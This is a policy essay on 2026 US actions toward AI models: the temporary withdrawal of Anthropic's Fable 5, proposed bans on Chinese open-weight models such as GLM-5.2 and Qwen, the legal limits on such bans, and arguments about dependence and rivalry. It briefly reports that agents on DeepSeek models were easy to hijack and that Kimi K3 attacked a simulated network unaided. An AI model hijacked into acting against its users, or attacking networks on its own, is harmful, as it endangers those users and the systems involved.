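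The government's earlier conflict with Anthropic also makes its motive harder to judge. The company had tried to limit how the government used its models. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A court temporarily blocked parts of these measures in March. But the government also asked OpenAI to release its next models first to a small group of approved partners, so its concern about cyber ability was probably not just a pretext for punishing Anthropic.

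Whatever the motive, the episode shows a difference between open and closed models. Officials learned of a possible danger, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, and the model returned 19 days later with more safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights on the release date, people would have had three days to download them, and the letter could not have removed their copies.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

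The June letters also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights, since no government can switch off a downloaded copy. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. On 16 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets people use and alter them freely.

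The National Law Review reported that Chinese models already processed about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than a billion downloads and were the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figures show that restricting Chinese models would affect many businesses.

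In 2026, news reports described plans for selective bans on Chinese open-weight models. The NTIA had mainly considered whether to stop American developers from publishing weights, and had not analysed bans of this kind.

#### What a ban could do

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The first two questions have different answers for different kinds of ban:

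| Possible ban | Main effect | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| On use by federal agencies | Keeps the models out of government systems | Private use |
| On hosting by American cloud companies | Makes the models harder to use for people without their own hardware | Use of downloaded copies and foreign hosts |
| On all use in the United States | Stops most businesses from using the models openly | Use abroad and secret use by criminals |

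Export controls do little to restrict Americans' access to Chinese models, because an American who downloads one is importing it. The Commerce Department has separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024, it used them to ban sales of security software made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

These powers rest on an emergency law that exempts information and informational materials. In 2020, judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service. Someone who wanted to use a Chinese model could argue that weights are informational materials too. It is much easier for the government to control what its own agencies use than to stop private citizens from downloading weights.

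A ban within the United States would do little to reduce the dangers the NTIA studied, because criminals could still get the weights from abroad.

The case for a ban is stronger if the aim is to protect users, since CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack. But GLM-5.2 did much better, so the evidence supports security requirements for each model more than a ban based on nationality.

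#### The argument about dependence

Some of the concern is about dependence on Chinese companies rather than weapons or hacking. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's release of free models to the strategy of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. On this view, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the technology around them and profit from their customers' dependence.

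This argument has some merit, since a company that builds its products around one family of models may also buy cloud services from the developer and rely on it for improvements. But dependence on open weights is weaker than dependence on an API. If the developer raises its prices or stops releasing new weights, customers can keep running the version they have or pay someone else to host it.

Other countries have few alternatives to American and Chinese models. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop the most advanced models. Singapore's national language model and a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen, a Chinese model. If the United States restricts its own open models, countries that want a model they can run themselves are likely to turn to Chinese ones. A U.S. ban on Chinese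 models at home would not stop those countries from using them.

#### Promotion and its critics

The dispute over Chinese models was therefore also about whether the United States should publish more models of its own. In July 2026, supporters of open models argued their case in a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The evidence on dependence supports their position, since businesses that want to run a model themselves need an American open-weight model good enough to use in place of a Chinese one.

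Anthropic refused to sign the letter. Amodei's proposal to review open and closed models alike would have the advantage of judging each model by what it can do. But developers of closed models have a commercial interest in rules that slow free competitors, and companies that gain from open models have the opposite interest, so neither side's position is good evidence about the risk.

The argument continued through the autumn, when two House committees published a report and the White House issued a statement on 24 November. The software industry made an appeal in December. Supporters of open models also had a bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, whose name, like the title of the July letter, presents open models as a question of national leadership.

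#### Risk or rivalry?

Rivalry explains a ban on only Chinese models better than a threshold of dangerous ability does. If officials had decided to intervene when an open-weight model could attack a company's network without human help, they might reasonably have considered acting on Kimi K3, which completed such an attack in one of ten attempts in a simulated network. But that threshold would also apply to an American open-weight model with the same ability, since a criminal could use either one.

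Treating models differently based on the developer's country could still make sense if the concern were sabotage, censorship or dependence on a rival, because those risks do vary by country. Officials would then need indicators for them, such as how often outsiders can hijack a model or how many critical systems rely on it. The NTIA's portfolio allowed for such indicators, along with responses short of a ban. For example, if hospitals depended on a single foreign developer, the government could help them test and maintain a second model.
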